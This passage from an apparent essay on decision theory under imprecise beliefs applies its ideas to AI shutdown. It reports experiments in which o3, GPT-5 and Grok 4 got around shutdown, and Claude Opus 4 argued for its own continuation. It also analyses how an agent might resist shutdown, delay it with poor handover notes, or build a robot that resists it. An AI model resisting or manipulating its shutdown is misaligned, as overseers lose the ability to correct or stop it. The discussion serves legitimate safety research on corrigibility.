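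Suppose a clinic's usual drug is worth 0.55 per patient. A new drug is worth either 0.8 or 0.3, and a single trial would show which. If the clinic's probabilities for the better value run from 0 to 1, the new drug's expected value runs from 0.3 to 0.8, and the clinic can't rank the two drugs. Because of inertia, it keeps prescribing the usual one. It then sees no results from the new drug, so its beliefs about that drug don't change, and it still can't rank the two when the next patient arrives. If the new drug had been the status quo, the clinic would have prescribed it out of inertia, and the first patient's result would have shown which drug was better.

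Looking ahead can break this loop. The clinic could try the new drug once and go back if it turns out to be the worse one. Under a function that gives the better value a probability of w, the trial gains 0.25 per patient from then on if the drug is better and loses 0.25 once if it is worse. With a discount factor of δ, the trial is worthwhile if

w > (1 − w)(1 − δ).

If the clinic's lowest probability is 0.1, this holds under every function once δ is above about 0.89. A clinic that patient will run the trial even though it can't yet rank the drugs. But if its lowest probability is 0, no amount of patience is enough, because under one function the trial is certain to lose 0.25 and gain nothing.

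Inertia needs a defense, and *Knightian decision theory. I* (2002), a later version of Bewley's theory, makes this a central aim. *On Deciding When to Decide* suggests that one possible reason to keep the status quo is that someone may have chosen it with care. Employees who know little about pensions might do well to accept the default contribution if the people who set it chose what suits most employees. This reason doesn't apply to a clinic whose usual drug is just the one it happened to start with.

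### A prior that predicts disaster

An agent with a single precise prior can be even harder to move from its current policy. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show this for AIXI, the idealized agent from the last section. For any policy a computer could follow, they construct a hypothesis that the world behaves normally while the agent keeps to that policy, but that the agent gets zero reward forever after any deviation. They call this outcome "hell" and a prior that gives the hypothesis a high probability a *dogmatic prior*.

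The prior weights the hell hypothesis and AIXI's ordinary mixture of hypotheses in the ratio 1 to ε, where ε is a small number. While the agent keeps to the policy, both predict the same observations, so Bayes' rule never changes the ratio. With ε = 0.1, the agent stays 91 percent confident that deviating leads to hell. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, deviating is worth at most 0.09, so the agent keeps to the policy as long as it expects more than 0.1 from doing so.

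This prior gives a positive probability to every environment in the class AIXI considers, so it doesn't rule out the true one. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI's behavior depends heavily on its prior and that acting on any prior leads to too little exploration. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) extends the construction to any Bayesian mixture over the same class of environments.

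The agent has no preference gap, since it firmly prefers to conform. But if its set of beliefs contained both a dogmatic prior and an ordinary prior that favored deviating, the unanimity rule would leave a gap that would stay open as long as the agent conformed.

If the agent deviated once and received any reward, it would know that the hell hypothesis was false. Leike and Hutter therefore suggest adding an exploration component. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* mentions *Thompson sampling*, in which the agent draws a hypothesis at random according to its current probabilities and acts as if it were true. In the example, about 9 percent of draws would come from the ordinary mixture, and some of these would lead the agent to deviate. But if the threat is real, a single test permanently ruins the agent's prospects.

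### Why trying shutdown does not help

In all these examples, the agent can learn about the action it avoids by taking it. The seller sees whether the customer buys at $3, and the clinic sees whether the patient recovers. The 2015 theorem assumes *observable payoffs*, meaning that if one choice could lead to two different payoffs, the agent's feedback must also differ. An agent that keeps making the same choice will then learn that choice's average payoff, even if it never learns exactly what its opponents do.

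Battigalli and colleagues drop this assumption by supposing that the choosers in the matching-pennies example don't see their payoffs. This could happen if the choosers want to reduce their opponents' consumption but never find out how much the opponents consume. A chooser can then play either game for years without learning anything about its value. A worst-case chooser can settle only on the fixed payoff, which a neutral chooser never takes. Choosers with strong but less extreme aversion can settle on any of the three options, depending on their beliefs. The list of stable choices therefore no longer simply grows with aversion.

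The agent also cannot observe the payoff of shutdown without a report, so repeating it would not narrow the agent's range of 0.3 to 0.8 for the others' success. Inertia works differently here than it did for the clinic. If shutdown were the status quo, the agent would keep accepting it, but its range would stay just as wide.

The usual remedies for untried actions also fail:

- **Patience.** A patient seller tries the high price because the result may improve later choices. A shutdown without a report gives the agent nothing it can use later, so the learning part of its index is zero at any discount factor. If nobody will restore the agent, it has no later choices to improve.
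- **Subsidized trials.** After two refusals, a payment of 65 cents would persuade the seller with a discount factor of 0.9 to try $3 once more. Any payment above 0.25 would make a trial of the new drug worthwhile for the clinic under every function in its set, and the result would close the gap. The same payment would persuade the agent to accept shutdown, since even the lowest value of 0.3 would then come to more than 0.55. But it would learn nothing, and the gap would return as soon as the payments stopped.
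- **Forced exploration.** A clinic that gives the new drug to a random 1 percent of patients will have about 100 results after 10,000 patients. An agent that accepts shutdown in a random 1 percent of 10,000 jobs will have been shut down about 100 times and still have no results.

These remedies make the agent take the action more often, but an agent that can't see the payoff needs better feedback. Battigalli and colleagues describe what guarantees that an agent ends up with the best action. If it observes its payoffs, it is enough that it learns the same things about the world whichever action it takes. If it doesn't observe them, it needs to see the state of the world after every choice. The agent in the example would need to find out each time whether the others could complete the work well, even when it had stayed on and finished the work itself.

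## Indirect evidence about outcomes the agent will not witness

An agent can have evidence about its shutdown without getting a report on it. Someone who buys life insurance will never see the payout, but can find out how often the insurer has paid other families and how often it has made them sue. If these facts change how likely the buyer thinks payment is, then "the insurer will pay" and "the insurer will refuse" are not observationally equivalent. Premise 2 of the argument for permanence, that nothing the agent witnesses bears on the hidden outcome, is then false for that buyer.

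Indirect evidence always needs an assumption that connects the cases somebody has seen with the one the agent won't see. Which assumption it needs depends on where the evidence comes from.

### Records of earlier shutdowns

Suppose the agent finds a long file on past shutdowns. The file shows how the work went in a share c of them, and 60 percent of those went well. The unrecorded shutdowns could all have gone badly or all have gone well, so the success rate over all past shutdowns lies between

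0.6c and 0.6c + (1 − c).

Manski applies the same worst-case reasoning to people who did not take an action. If the agent treats its own shutdown as a typical case, it can use that range for the probability of success.

| Share of shutdowns on record | Span for success | Staying on (0.55) against shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.3 to 0.8 | Gap |
| 90% | 0.54 to 0.64 | Gap |
| 95% | 0.57 to 0.62 | Shutdown preferred |

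The gap closes when coverage passes about 92 percent, because 0.6c then exceeds 0.55. Less coverage is enough if the results are more one-sided. If 80 percent of the recorded shutdowns went well, the agent prefers shutdown once coverage passes 69 percent. If only 30 percent went well, it prefers staying on once coverage passes 64 percent. With coverage below 45 percent, these bounds can't settle the choice even if every recorded shutdown went the same way.

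The bounds hold no matter how recording depends on results. If the agent assumes that recording doesn't depend on results, it can conclude that the unrecorded shutdowns also went well 60 percent of the time, and it would prefer shutdown at any level of coverage. But a team that ruined the work may not want to write it up. If successes are twice as likely as failures to be recorded, a recorded success rate of 60 percent means a true rate of 43 percent. Even if successes are only 23 percent more likely to be recorded, the true rate falls to 55 percent.

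Knowing the direction of the reporting bias can be enough to settle the agent's preference. If people mostly write reports when they have something to complain about, the unrecorded shutdowns went well at least 60 percent of the time. With half of all shutdowns recorded, the overall success rate is then between 0.6 and 0.8, and the agent prefers shutdown. If people mostly write up successes, the rate is between 0.3 and 0.6, and the gap in the agent's preferences remains.

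The agent's own shutdown may also differ from the ones on file, perhaps because its job is much larger. The records don't establish that its case is typical, which is therefore an assumption, like Holland's assumption that two units respond alike. Suppose the agent assigns probability e to its case being unlike any before, and has no idea how such a case would go. With 95 percent coverage, its lowest probability of success is 0.57(1 − e), which falls below 0.55 once e exceeds 3.5 percent. Completing the file would raise that limit only to about 8 percent. If the file were complete and 80 percent of shutdowns had gone well, the agent could put e as high as 31 percent and still prefer shutdown.

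### Testimony

The agent's colleagues may tell it that they will do the work well. The strength of this evidence depends on how much more often colleagues make that promise when they would succeed than when they would fail. Suppose colleagues who would succeed make it 90 percent of the time, and those who would fail make it 30 percent of the time. Hearing the promise then triples the odds of success. A probability of 0.3 rises to 0.56 and one of 0.8 rises to 0.92, so the agent prefers shutdown.

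The promise has to multiply the odds by at least 2.9 to close the gap. If everybody makes it regardless, the factor is one and the span doesn't change. If the agent knows only that the factor is between one and five, its span widens to 0.3 to 0.95, as can happen with other signals of uncertain quality.

An agent can estimate the factor from promises whose results it has seen, such as the same colleagues' promises about smaller jobs. It then has to assume that those colleagues are equally reliable when it isn't there to check.

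### Restarts with logs

A shutdown can be temporary. In June 2026, the AI company Anthropic suspended two of its Claude language models, Fable and Mythos 5, for all users after the US government barred foreign nationals from using them. Fortune (2026) reported that the government relaxed the controls about two weeks later. After such a suspension, people could give a restarted system logs of what happened in the meantime.

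Using such logs as evidence about a permanent shutdown requires assuming that they are complete and that nobody has tampered with them. It also requires assuming that people treat a system's work the same way whether or not they expect the system back. This second assumption may well be false, since a colleague who expects to hand the work back has a reason to keep it in order.

Restarts can also be a biased sample of handovers. Suppose 70 percent of handovers go well. Operators restart the agent after 80 percent of the failures, because they need help, but after only 20 percent of the successes. Failures followed by a restart then make up 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 of all handovers, and successes followed by a restart make up 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14. An agent that relied on its own logs would see a success rate of about 37 percent and stay on, even though shutdown was the better option.

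### Other agents' shutdowns

An agent that keeps running after others stop can observe what happens to their work, whether or not anyone restarts them. The agent with 40 handovers to study closed its gap this way, but it treated every handover as the same kind of case as its own.

The agent could give the other agents' handovers less weight. If each counts as a quarter of a case, the 40 handovers, 27 of which went well, narrow its span only to between 0.49 and 0.74, which does not close the gap. Closing it would take more than 80 handovers at the same success rate. Extra cases can therefore make up for limited relevance, but only if the differences between the other agents and this one average out. If the other agents all had easier jobs, watching more of them would make the agent more confident but not more accurate.

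### General knowledge of people and institutions

A buyer who cannot find records of an insurer still knows that courts enforce contracts and that an insurer with a reputation for refusing valid claims will lose customers. An agent may likewise know that its colleagues get paid only if the work is finished. Relying on such knowledge means assuming that the usual incentives apply in this case and that nothing stronger works against them.

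General knowledge is especially useful for filling in what records leave out. With 90 percent coverage, the lower limit was 0.54 because the agent allowed for the possibility that every unrecorded shutdown went badly. If it has good reason to think that at least one in five of them went well, the lower limit rises to 0.54 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.56, and it prefers shutdown. With half coverage, it would need to be confident of a much stronger claim, that more than half of the unrecorded shutdowns went well.

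### What Anthropic has said about retired models

Developers have begun to say publicly what happens to AI systems after withdrawal. Anthropic regularly retires older models because the cost of keeping models available grows with their number. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), the company promised to keep the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of all models that are publicly released or in significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. Anthropic also said it would interview models about their development and use when it retires them, and record any preferences they express about future models, but it did not commit to acting on those preferences.

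Safety was part of the reason. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued for its continued existence when it faced replacement and resorted to what Anthropic calls "concerning misaligned behaviors" when it had no other options.

Anthropic had not changed the commitments by October 2026, but it went beyond them for one model. It retired Claude Opus 3 on January 5, 2026. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* explained that paying users could still use the model and developers could request access. Anthropic also gave the model a newsletter for essays because the model had asked in its interview for a way to share its reflections. Anthropic did not commit to doing the same for other models.

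These statements are testimony, and outsiders can check some of it. Anyone with a paid account can find out whether Opus 3 is still available. Users cannot check this way whether Anthropic still has the weights of a model it no longer offers, so they have to rely on the company's word and on its interest in a reputation for keeping its word.

Keeping a model's weights also makes restoration possible, but doesn't make it likely. An agent might value shutdown at 1 if somebody later restores it and at 0 otherwise. Even if the promise convinced the agent that its weights would survive, its estimate of the probability of restoration could still span 0.1 to 0.9. It would then be unable to rank shutdown against a guaranteed outcome worth 0.55. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* page expresses a hope of making past models available again "at some point", which hardly narrows the range.

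The statements don't help answer the question in the running example, whether others will do the agent's work well. By early December 2026, Anthropic had listed 20 retired model versions, eight of them retired since it made the commitments. For each one, the list gives the retirement date and a recommended replacement, but not how users' work went after the switch. Its coverage of those outcomes is therefore zero, and the worst-case span for the share that went well is 0 to 1. Evidence about the quality of the work would have to come from users or from tests of the replacements.

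Opus 3 is retired but not shut down in the sense used here, because it still receives observations. In its interview, it said it hoped that what people learned from it would help them build better systems. Its developers say they may experiment with giving it news or company updates when it writes its essays. If they do, it could receive evidence about whether that hope came true.

Retirement interviews provide evidence about a model's attitude to being retired, but not about what will happen afterwards. Anthropic concedes that the answers may depend on the context and on how much the model trusts the company. *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment* (Starlight, 2026), written on behalf of the research group Anima Labs, reports that older Claude models are often strongly averse to their retirement and newer ones much less so. Starlight suspects that the newer models have adapted to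 an unhealthy relationship with Anthropic.

### Effects that nobody will report in time

Records, testimony and logs all depend on somebody having seen how similar cases turned out. Nobody can provide such observations for the effects of present actions over the next thousand years. Some philosophers conclude that we are *clueless* about which of our actions have better consequences overall.

*Cluelessness* (Greaves, 2016) separates two versions of the problem. In one, you stop to help an old lady across the road. This slightly delays other people's journeys, which changes when some of them conceive a child and therefore which child they have. Everything that child does is then partly a result of your stopping. These effects are probably far larger than the benefit to the old lady, and we can't expect them to cancel out. If 10,000 independent effects each add or subtract one unit at random,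 the total will on average be about 80 units away from zero.

Greaves argues that this "simple" cluelessness is harmless. For any story in which helping the old lady leads to a murderous dictator, there is an equally plausible story in which not helping her does. If you give the two stories in each such pair equal probabilities, the unforeseeable effects add nothing to the difference in expected value, and you should help her. The argument relies on a principle of indifference. Greaves accepts that the unrestricted principle leads to contradictions and that nobody yet knows how to restrict it correctly, but thinks a correctly restricted version would clearly cover this case.

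"Complex" cluelessness arises when there are real reasons on both sides and no clear way to weigh them. Greaves's example is a charity that distributes bednets against malaria. Its evaluators count the deaths it prevents among young children, but preventing those deaths also affects the size of the population for generations. There are serious arguments both that a larger population is good and that it is bad, and the resulting benefit or harm could be larger than the direct benefit. Unlike the stories about the dictator, these arguments do not mirror each other, so indifference gives no reason to treat them as equally strong. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that the distinction between simple and complex cases fails, which would make the problem worse than Greaves believes.

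Greaves explores the idea that people in complex cases should have a set of beliefs whose members disagree about which action is best. Under the unanimity rule, that disagreement leaves a belief-based gap in their preferences. If a donation has a direct benefit of 1 and an expected long-run effect of anywhere from −5 to 5, its total value lies between −4 and 6. If new evidence showed that the direct benefit was 2, the range would move to between −3 and 7, and the donor still couldn't rank giving against not giving. *Should you go with your best guess?* makes the similar point that researching the tractable parts of a question won't settle the choice if the answer still depends on the intractable parts.

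This gap does not fit premise 2. A great deal of evidence bears on whether population growth is good, including economic history and data on natural resources. This evidence can change every probability function in the donor's set without making the functions agree. The gap may last because the donor has no good way to weigh the evidence.

### Consequences nobody has thought of

DiGiovanni (2025), in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, bases a broader argument on the fact that we can't even conceive of many relevant futures. It concerns impartial altruists, who want to do the most good for everyone, wherever and whenever they live. DiGiovanni (2026) later set out the argument in a summary, also called *Cluelessness*, with three premises:

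1. To prefer action A to action B on impartial grounds, we need reason to expect that an idealized version of ourselves, able to add up all the consequences, would give A the higher expected value.
2. If our understanding of the consequences is too coarse, we have no such reason, and we should not force a comparison.
3. Our understanding of the total consequences of any two actions is that coarse.

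Impartial altruism therefore gives us no reason to prefer any action to another. We can still care about honesty or compassion, so DiGiovanni does not conclude that nothing matters.

One objection is that we also overlook possible consequences in everyday decisions, and we are surely not clueless about those. DiGiovanni replies that we can trust our judgment when we understand the mechanisms well and have a history of success in similar cases. The agent facing shutdown has much the same resources in the general knowledge and records available to it. We have neither that understanding nor that track record for effects on the whole future, and people who study those effects have repeatedly found new considerations that reversed their conclusions.

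Another reply is that unknown good and bad consequences cancel out in expectation. DiGiovanni answers that not knowing whether they are good or bad overall is no reason to treat them as exactly balanced, and that discovering one new consequence should change our view of the others. This answer seems right for complex cases but is less convincing for actions like helping the old lady, where Greaves can point to a specific symmetry.

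### Acting on a best guess

Many people think that an agent should respond to all this by acting on its best estimate. Greaves describes a skeptic who says that a rational agent adopts one probability function and maximizes expected value, and allows that the skeptic may be right. Greaves also notes that choosing a career or deciding whether to have children involves conflicting reasons of the same kind, and that most people manage without feeling paralyzed. These cases show that people can act without a clear ranking of their options, so being able to choose doesn't show that they have one.

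Forecasting provides a better argument. *Should you go with your best guess?* quotes a critic, Lewis, who points out that people's precise forecasts on hard geopolitical questions beat chance. Lewis infers that similar thinking should give us better-than-nothing guesses about which actions are better. If a guess about the sign of a long-run effect is right 51 percent of the time, and the effect is worth 100 or −100, following the guess gains 2 on average.

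The calculation depends on the guess being right more than half the time. If the agent knows only that its reliability is between 45 and 55 percent, following the guess is worth between −10 and 10, and the gap returns. Geopolitical forecasters can check their accuracy within a few years, but nobody can check forecasts about the distant future in time to use the results. *Should you go with your best guess?* argues that our intuitions about unfamiliar subjects may be systematically biased, so we can't assume they are even slightly better than chance. The forecasting record is a good reason to use best guesses about the next few years, but extending it over centuries requires an assumption about how accuracy declines with time, which we can't get from the record.

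A more recent reply, by Elliott Thornley, accepts imprecise beliefs but argues that some actions are ruled out even for an agent with many probability functions. If an action is not best under any function in the agent's set, then under standard assumptions some random mixture of other actions beats it under all of them. Aldred and Tremlett (2026) report in *Results* that Thornley's essay won first prize among 76 entries in a competition for critiques of DiGiovanni's argument.

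The shutdown example shows this if we add a third option, a partial handover worth 0.1 + 0.7p, where p is the probability that the others succeed and ranges from 0.3 to 0.8. The partial handover beats staying on when p is 0.8, by 0.66 to 0.55, and beats shutdown when p is 0.3, by 0.31 to 0.3, so the unanimity rule doesn't exclude it in favor of either option. But tossing a fair coin between staying on and shutdown is worth 0.275 + 0.5p, which is more than the partial handover is worth for every p in the range, so the agent can reject the partial handover without settling on a single probability.

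The original gap remains, since staying on is best under some functions and shutdown is best under others. Thornley suggests that the agent could pick the option favored by the number it would give if forced to name one. The agent would use this best guess only to choose among options that its beliefs already permit. The competition's judges, who included DiGiovanni, saw some promise in the winning essays but said their minds had not changed much.

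Cluelessness about long-run effects can unsettle a preference that good records had settled. With 95 percent coverage, the agent's range for success was 0.57 to 0.62, and it preferred shutdown. Suppose its objective also covers all future consequences of its choice, and it thinks the long-run effects of shutting down instead of staying on could be worth anything from −0.2 to 0.2 in expectation. Shutdown is then worth between 0.37 and 0.82, and no records of past handovers will narrow that range much. The agent still prefers shutdown if its objective covers only the job, or if the long-run effects are symmetric in the way Greaves describes and so add zero.

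## Belief-based gaps as a way to make agents accept shutdown

If an agent can't rank shutdown against staying on because it doesn't know what would follow, it has no preference for avoiding shutdown and might seem safe to switch off. Some researchers want to build AI agents with preference gaps about shutdown, but the gaps they propose don't come from this kind of ignorance.

### The shutdown problem

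An agent with goals usually has a reason to keep running, because doing so helps it achieve them. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) describes the task of designing agents that shut down when someone presses a shutdown button, don't try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursue their goals competently.

A second essay called *The Shutdown Problem*, by Thornley, gives a short proof that agents with complete preferences will struggle to meet all three conditions. Suppose an agent prefers a long run in which it makes $2 to an equally long run in which it makes $1, and compare both with some shorter run. If the agent is indifferent between the short run and the $1 run, it must prefer the $2 run to the short run, because any improvement breaks a tie. If it is indifferent between the short run and the $2 run, it must prefer the short run to the $1 run. A useful agent also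 prefers $4 to $3 and so on, so it can be indifferent between the short run and at most one of these long runs. In every other case it has a preference about when it shuts down, so it may have a reason to interfere with the button.

Preference gaps avoid this result. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposes training agents to have *preferences only between same-length trajectories* (POST), where a trajectory is a possible history of the agent up to its shutdown. Such an agent prefers $2 to $1 in trajectories of the same length, but has no preference between any two trajectories of different lengths. Thornley defines these terms by behavior, so an agent prefers X to Y if it would always choose X, and lacks a preference between them if it would choose at random.

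Thornley argues that this does not mean the agent would choose at random whether to resist shutdown. A competent agent is never certain when shutdown will come, so each of its options gives some probability to every possible length. The important property is then *neutrality*, which means that the agent never gives up anything it values to shift probability from one length to another.

For example, consider an agent that wants paperclips. If it allows shutdown, it makes one paperclip now and has a 10 percent chance of surviving to make two more. If it resists, it makes none now but has a 90 percent chance of surviving to make two. Resisting has the higher expected total, 1.8 paperclips to 1.2. A neutral agent instead compares the options separately for early and late shutdown. If shutdown comes early, allowing it gives 1 paperclip and resisting gives 0. If shutdown comes late, allowing it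 gives 3 and resisting gives 2. The agent allows shutdown because doing so gives more paperclips in both cases.

POST alone does not imply neutrality. Thornley adds the condition that an agent with no preference between some outcomes won't give anything up to make one of them more likely. If you have no preference among the ice cream flavors on a prize wheel, you won't bribe the seller to bias the spin.

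Under some further conditions, the agent adds up each option's value over the possible lengths of time before shutdown and ignores how likely each length is. This lets it invest. Taking $1 now is worth $1 whether shutdown comes early or late, for a sum of $2. Investing to get $3 later is worth nothing if shutdown comes early and $3 if it comes late, for a sum of $3, so the agent invests.

### Training agents to be neutral

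Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, introduced a reward function for this purpose called DReST, short for "Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories". The agent plays the same small game many times without remembering its earlier choices. In round i, collecting a coin of value c earns it

λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m,

where λ is a constant between 0 and 1, a is the number of earlier rounds in which the agent chose the same length, k is the number of lengths available, and m is the most it could collect at that length.

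Suppose λ is 0.9, there are two lengths, and the agent chose the short one in the first round. Choosing the short length again multiplies its second-round reward by 0.95, while choosing the long one multiplies it by 1.05. Because the agent can't remember its last choice, it can't alternate, and it does best by choosing each length with equal probability. Dividing by m removes the advantage of the longer game. Thornley and colleagues prove that the best policies under this reward choose each length with equal probability and collect as much as possible at each.

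Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, trained agents on grids of up to five by five cells, which contained coins and a button that delays shutdown. An agent could therefore choose a shorter or longer run. They measured *usefulness* as the share of the coin value available in a run of the chosen length that the agent collected. They measured *neutrality* as the entropy of the agent's choice of length, which is 0 if it always chooses the same length and 1 if it chooses each half the time. On 200 grids not used in training, agents trained with two standard algorithms scored about 0.75 on both measures. They were also 11 and 18 percent more useful than agents rewarded only for coins, perhaps because choosing at random kept them from overfitting to the training grids.

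A later account of the project, also called *Towards shutdownable agents*, covers two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. Before training, Qwen chose the longer history 99.5 percent of the time and Llama 79 percent. After training, both chose it about half the time and almost always picked the best option of the length they chose.

In a harder test, the models could give something up to make late shutdown more likely, a choice their training had not included. Training reduced Qwen's average probability of doing this from 0.62 to 0.30, and Llama's from 0.42 to 0.23. Before training, it was the most likely choice on 59 percent of prompts for Qwen and 53 percent for Llama. After training, it was the most likely choice on less than 1 percent of prompts for each model.

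This is encouraging, but a fully neutral model would never give anything up to influence shutdown. Llama also became reluctant to influence shutdown even when doing so was better for every trajectory length, so it may have learned a cruder rule to leave shutdown alone. The models also chose from short lists of options, which is much simpler than working as agents on long tasks. *ShutdownMod* (2026) shows how to turn any recorded agent run into a shutdown test, which could help fill that gap in the evidence.

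### Is the cost worth paying?

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) doubts that the problem is as hard as the theorems suggest. Thornley's theorem describes what an agent prefers when nobody has asked it to stop. Thorstad's dog wants to eat something it has found on a walk, but drops it when told to. A request to shut down could likewise change an agent's preference, either because the request is evidence that carrying on would be harmful or because the agent cares what people want. Thorstad grants that agents won't always do what we want, but thinks it takes much more argument to show that they would ignore an emphatic warning of catastrophe.

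Thorstad also finds the experimental evidence thin. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 language models a series of math problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger their shutdown. Three models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, got around the shutdown in 88 to 95 percent of runs. An instruction to comply cut this to 2 percent or less for o3 and GPT-5, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. Other researchers eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining that they should ask for the next problem in order to shut down. Unclear instructions therefore seem to explain much of the resistance, although ideally an agent's acceptance of shutdown would not depend on careful wording.

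Thorstad also objects that POST imposes a high "safety tax" on performance. A perfectly neutral agent in a grid presses the delay button only half the time, even if a longer game would let it collect a thousand times as much. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that the usefulness score does not capture this loss, because it compares the agent only with others that chose the same game length.

Outside such grids, a neutral agent would not usually choose between lengths at random, but its neutrality would still lead to some bad choices. In one of Thornley's examples, an agent can earn its user $1 honestly or $2 by stealing. If it works honestly, it has a 99 percent chance of staying on to earn another $100. If it steals, that chance is 1 percent. Honest work is worth $100 in expectation and stealing only $3, but the neutral agent steals because stealing earns a dollar more whether shutdown comes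 early or late. Thornley replies that the operators can then shut the agent down and retrain it to avoid theft. That works well when people can correct the mistake, but poorly when the harm is irreversible.

### Taste or belief

The gaps in this proposal are meant to be matters of taste. Thornley says that neutral agents can have accurate beliefs about how their actions affect the timing of shutdown, but don't care about the timing. Thornley considers this better than giving an agent a false belief, such as that shutdown is impossible, because the agent might discover the truth. The behavioral definition of a gap doesn't mention its source, since an agent might choose at random because of its tastes or its beliefs. But POST requires the gap to remain after any improvement to either option, and the gap in the running example can't, because no probability function in the agent's set gives shutdown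 a value above 0.8.

The table shows what happens to each kind of gap when the agent's options or beliefs change. At the start, staying on is worth 0.55 and shutdown is worth between 0.3 and 0.8.

| Change | Belief-based gap | POST gap |
|---|---|---|
| Staying on rises to 0.60 | Remains | Remains |
| Staying on rises to 0.85 | Agent prefers staying on | Remains |
| Beliefs narrow to 0.57 to 0.62 | Agent prefers shutdown | Remains |
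| Beliefs narrow to 0.3 to 0.5 | Agent prefers staying on | Remains |

So ignorance would protect the operators only when staying on was not too valuable and the agent had not learned too much.

Even while it lasts, a belief-based gap does not make the agent neutral. Suppose the operators will shut the agent down with a probability of 90 percent, and the agent can cut this to 10 percent at a cost of 0.02. If the others would succeed with probability p, its options are worth:

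- allowing: 0.9p + 0.1 × 0.55
- resisting: 0.1p + 0.9 × 0.55 − 0.02

Resisting is better by 0.18 when p is 0.3, but allowing is better by 0.22 when p is 0.8, so the agent has a gap between the two. The unanimity rule doesn't forbid resisting unless resisting carries a penalty of more than 0.2.

A neutral agent would refuse to pay even 0.02. Thornley derives this from the condition that the agent won't pay to bias the wheel. That condition is plausible when you lack a preference because you don't care which flavor you get, but much less plausible when you lack one because you don't know which outcome is the bad one. A taste-based gap combined with the unanimity rule would also allow the agent to resist shutdown, so neutrality depends on the extra condition as well as on the gap.

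### How the agent chooses inside the gap

The unanimity rule permits either option, so the agent needs another rule to choose between them. Thornley uses *maximality*: the agent first rejects any option it likes less than another available one, then chooses at random among the rest. A neutral agent rejects costly resistance at the first step, but an agent with a belief-based gap rejects neither option, so it sometimes resists.

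Under a rule that favors the status quo, like Bewley's inertia, the agent follows the default. If the operators could make shutdown the default whenever they ask for it, the agent would accept it as long as staying on was worth no more than 0.8. This is probably the best version of the idea, but the protection comes mostly from the default, and the agent might have reason to influence what that default is. Thornley also points out that some sets of options have no obvious status quo.

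An agent that considers only the worst case values shutdown at 0.3 and avoids it. In the example above, it would give up as much as 0.2 in value to make shutdown less likely. An agent that considers only the best case values shutdown at 0.8 and tries to bring it about, which a solution to the shutdown problem must also prevent. The same ignorance can therefore lead an agent to accept shutdown, resist it or seek it.

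Gaps can also lead to losses over a series of choices. An agent might trade staying on at 0.56 for shutdown, then trade shutdown for staying on at 0.55. John Wentworth and David Lorell argued that preference gaps lead agents to follow strategies that are worse than some alternative whatever happens. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* presents theorems against this claim, and Thornley suggests that an agent can avoid such losses by making a plan and sticking to it.

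But avoiding these losses may gradually turn gaps into preferences, which participants in the debate call "trammelling". In the discussion of *What's hard about the shutdown problem*, a defender of the proposal replies that trammelling affects only gaps, whereas the agent already prefers not to resist shutdown. This reply doesn't work for a belief-based gap, because that gap is between allowing shutdown and resisting it.

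### Seeking, avoiding and shaping evidence

Operators who relied on an agent's ignorance would have to keep it from seeing good records of past shutdowns. Records with 95 percent coverage were enough to narrow its range to between 0.57 and 0.62, and an agent with that range would prefer shutdown and might try to cause it.

The agent, meanwhile, would have a reason to find out more. Suppose a test could show in advance whether the others would do the work well. If the result was good, the agent would shut down and get 1. If it was bad, the agent would stay on and get 0.55. Before the test, this plan is worth

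p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0.55 = 0.55 + 0.45p.

For every p from 0.3 to 0.8, that is at least 0.135 more than staying on and at least 0.11 more than shutdown. Under the unanimity rule, the agent would therefore prefer taking the test to either option if the test reduced the value of the outcome by less than 0.11, even though it can't rank the two options. Under a worst-case rule, it might avoid some kinds of evidence, as in the earlier lamp example.

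An agent might also shape the evidence that people see. If the operators wait to shut it down until its handover notes look adequate, it can delay the shutdown by writing poor notes. This may be worth doing under the more pessimistic functions in its set, so the unanimity rule doesn't exclude it.

Neutral agents have a related problem, which Thornley calls "managing the news". In one example, before an agent learns whether its later earnings will be good or bad, it can build a robot that will resist shutdown only if the news is good. With the robot, good news makes up a larger share of the cases where shutdown comes late, which raises the agent's expected earnings given late shutdown from $2.50 to $3.33. Its earnings given early shutdown stay the same, so a neutral agent builds the robot. Thornley expects this to be a minor problem in practice, partly because such commitments use up resources.

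### Deferring to someone who knows more

Uncertainty can give an agent a positive reason to accept shutdown if the person with the switch knows more than the agent. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modeled this in 2017 with the *off-switch game*. In the game, an AI can take some action, switch itself off, or wait and let a human decide. Both want to satisfy the human's preferences, but only the human knows them.

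Suppose the action is worth 1 if the human wants it and −1 if not, and the AI thinks there is a 60 percent chance the human wants it. Acting at once is worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, and switching off is worth 0. Waiting is worth 0.6, because the human will block the action if they don't want it.

This advantage shrinks as the AI learns. Once it is 99 percent sure that the human wants the action, acting is worth 0.98 and waiting 0.99. If the human makes the wrong decision 5 percent of the time, waiting is better only while the AI is less than 95 percent sure.

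The agent in the running example could defer for the same reason. If its operators share its objective and know whether the others can do the work, leaving the decision to them is worth 0.55 + 0.45p, the same as the test. The agent then prefers to defer under every function in its set, and would still do so if the operators decided wrongly up to 23 percent of the time. It accepts shutdown because it definitely prefers to let them decide, so it doesn't need a gap. But this works only if the agent has the right objective, whereas Thornley designed POST for agents that may have the wrong one.

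The human may also lack information that the AI has. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, give an example in which an AI helps someone delete files. The human knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the AI knows whether the code is of the legacy or the modern type. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

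| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

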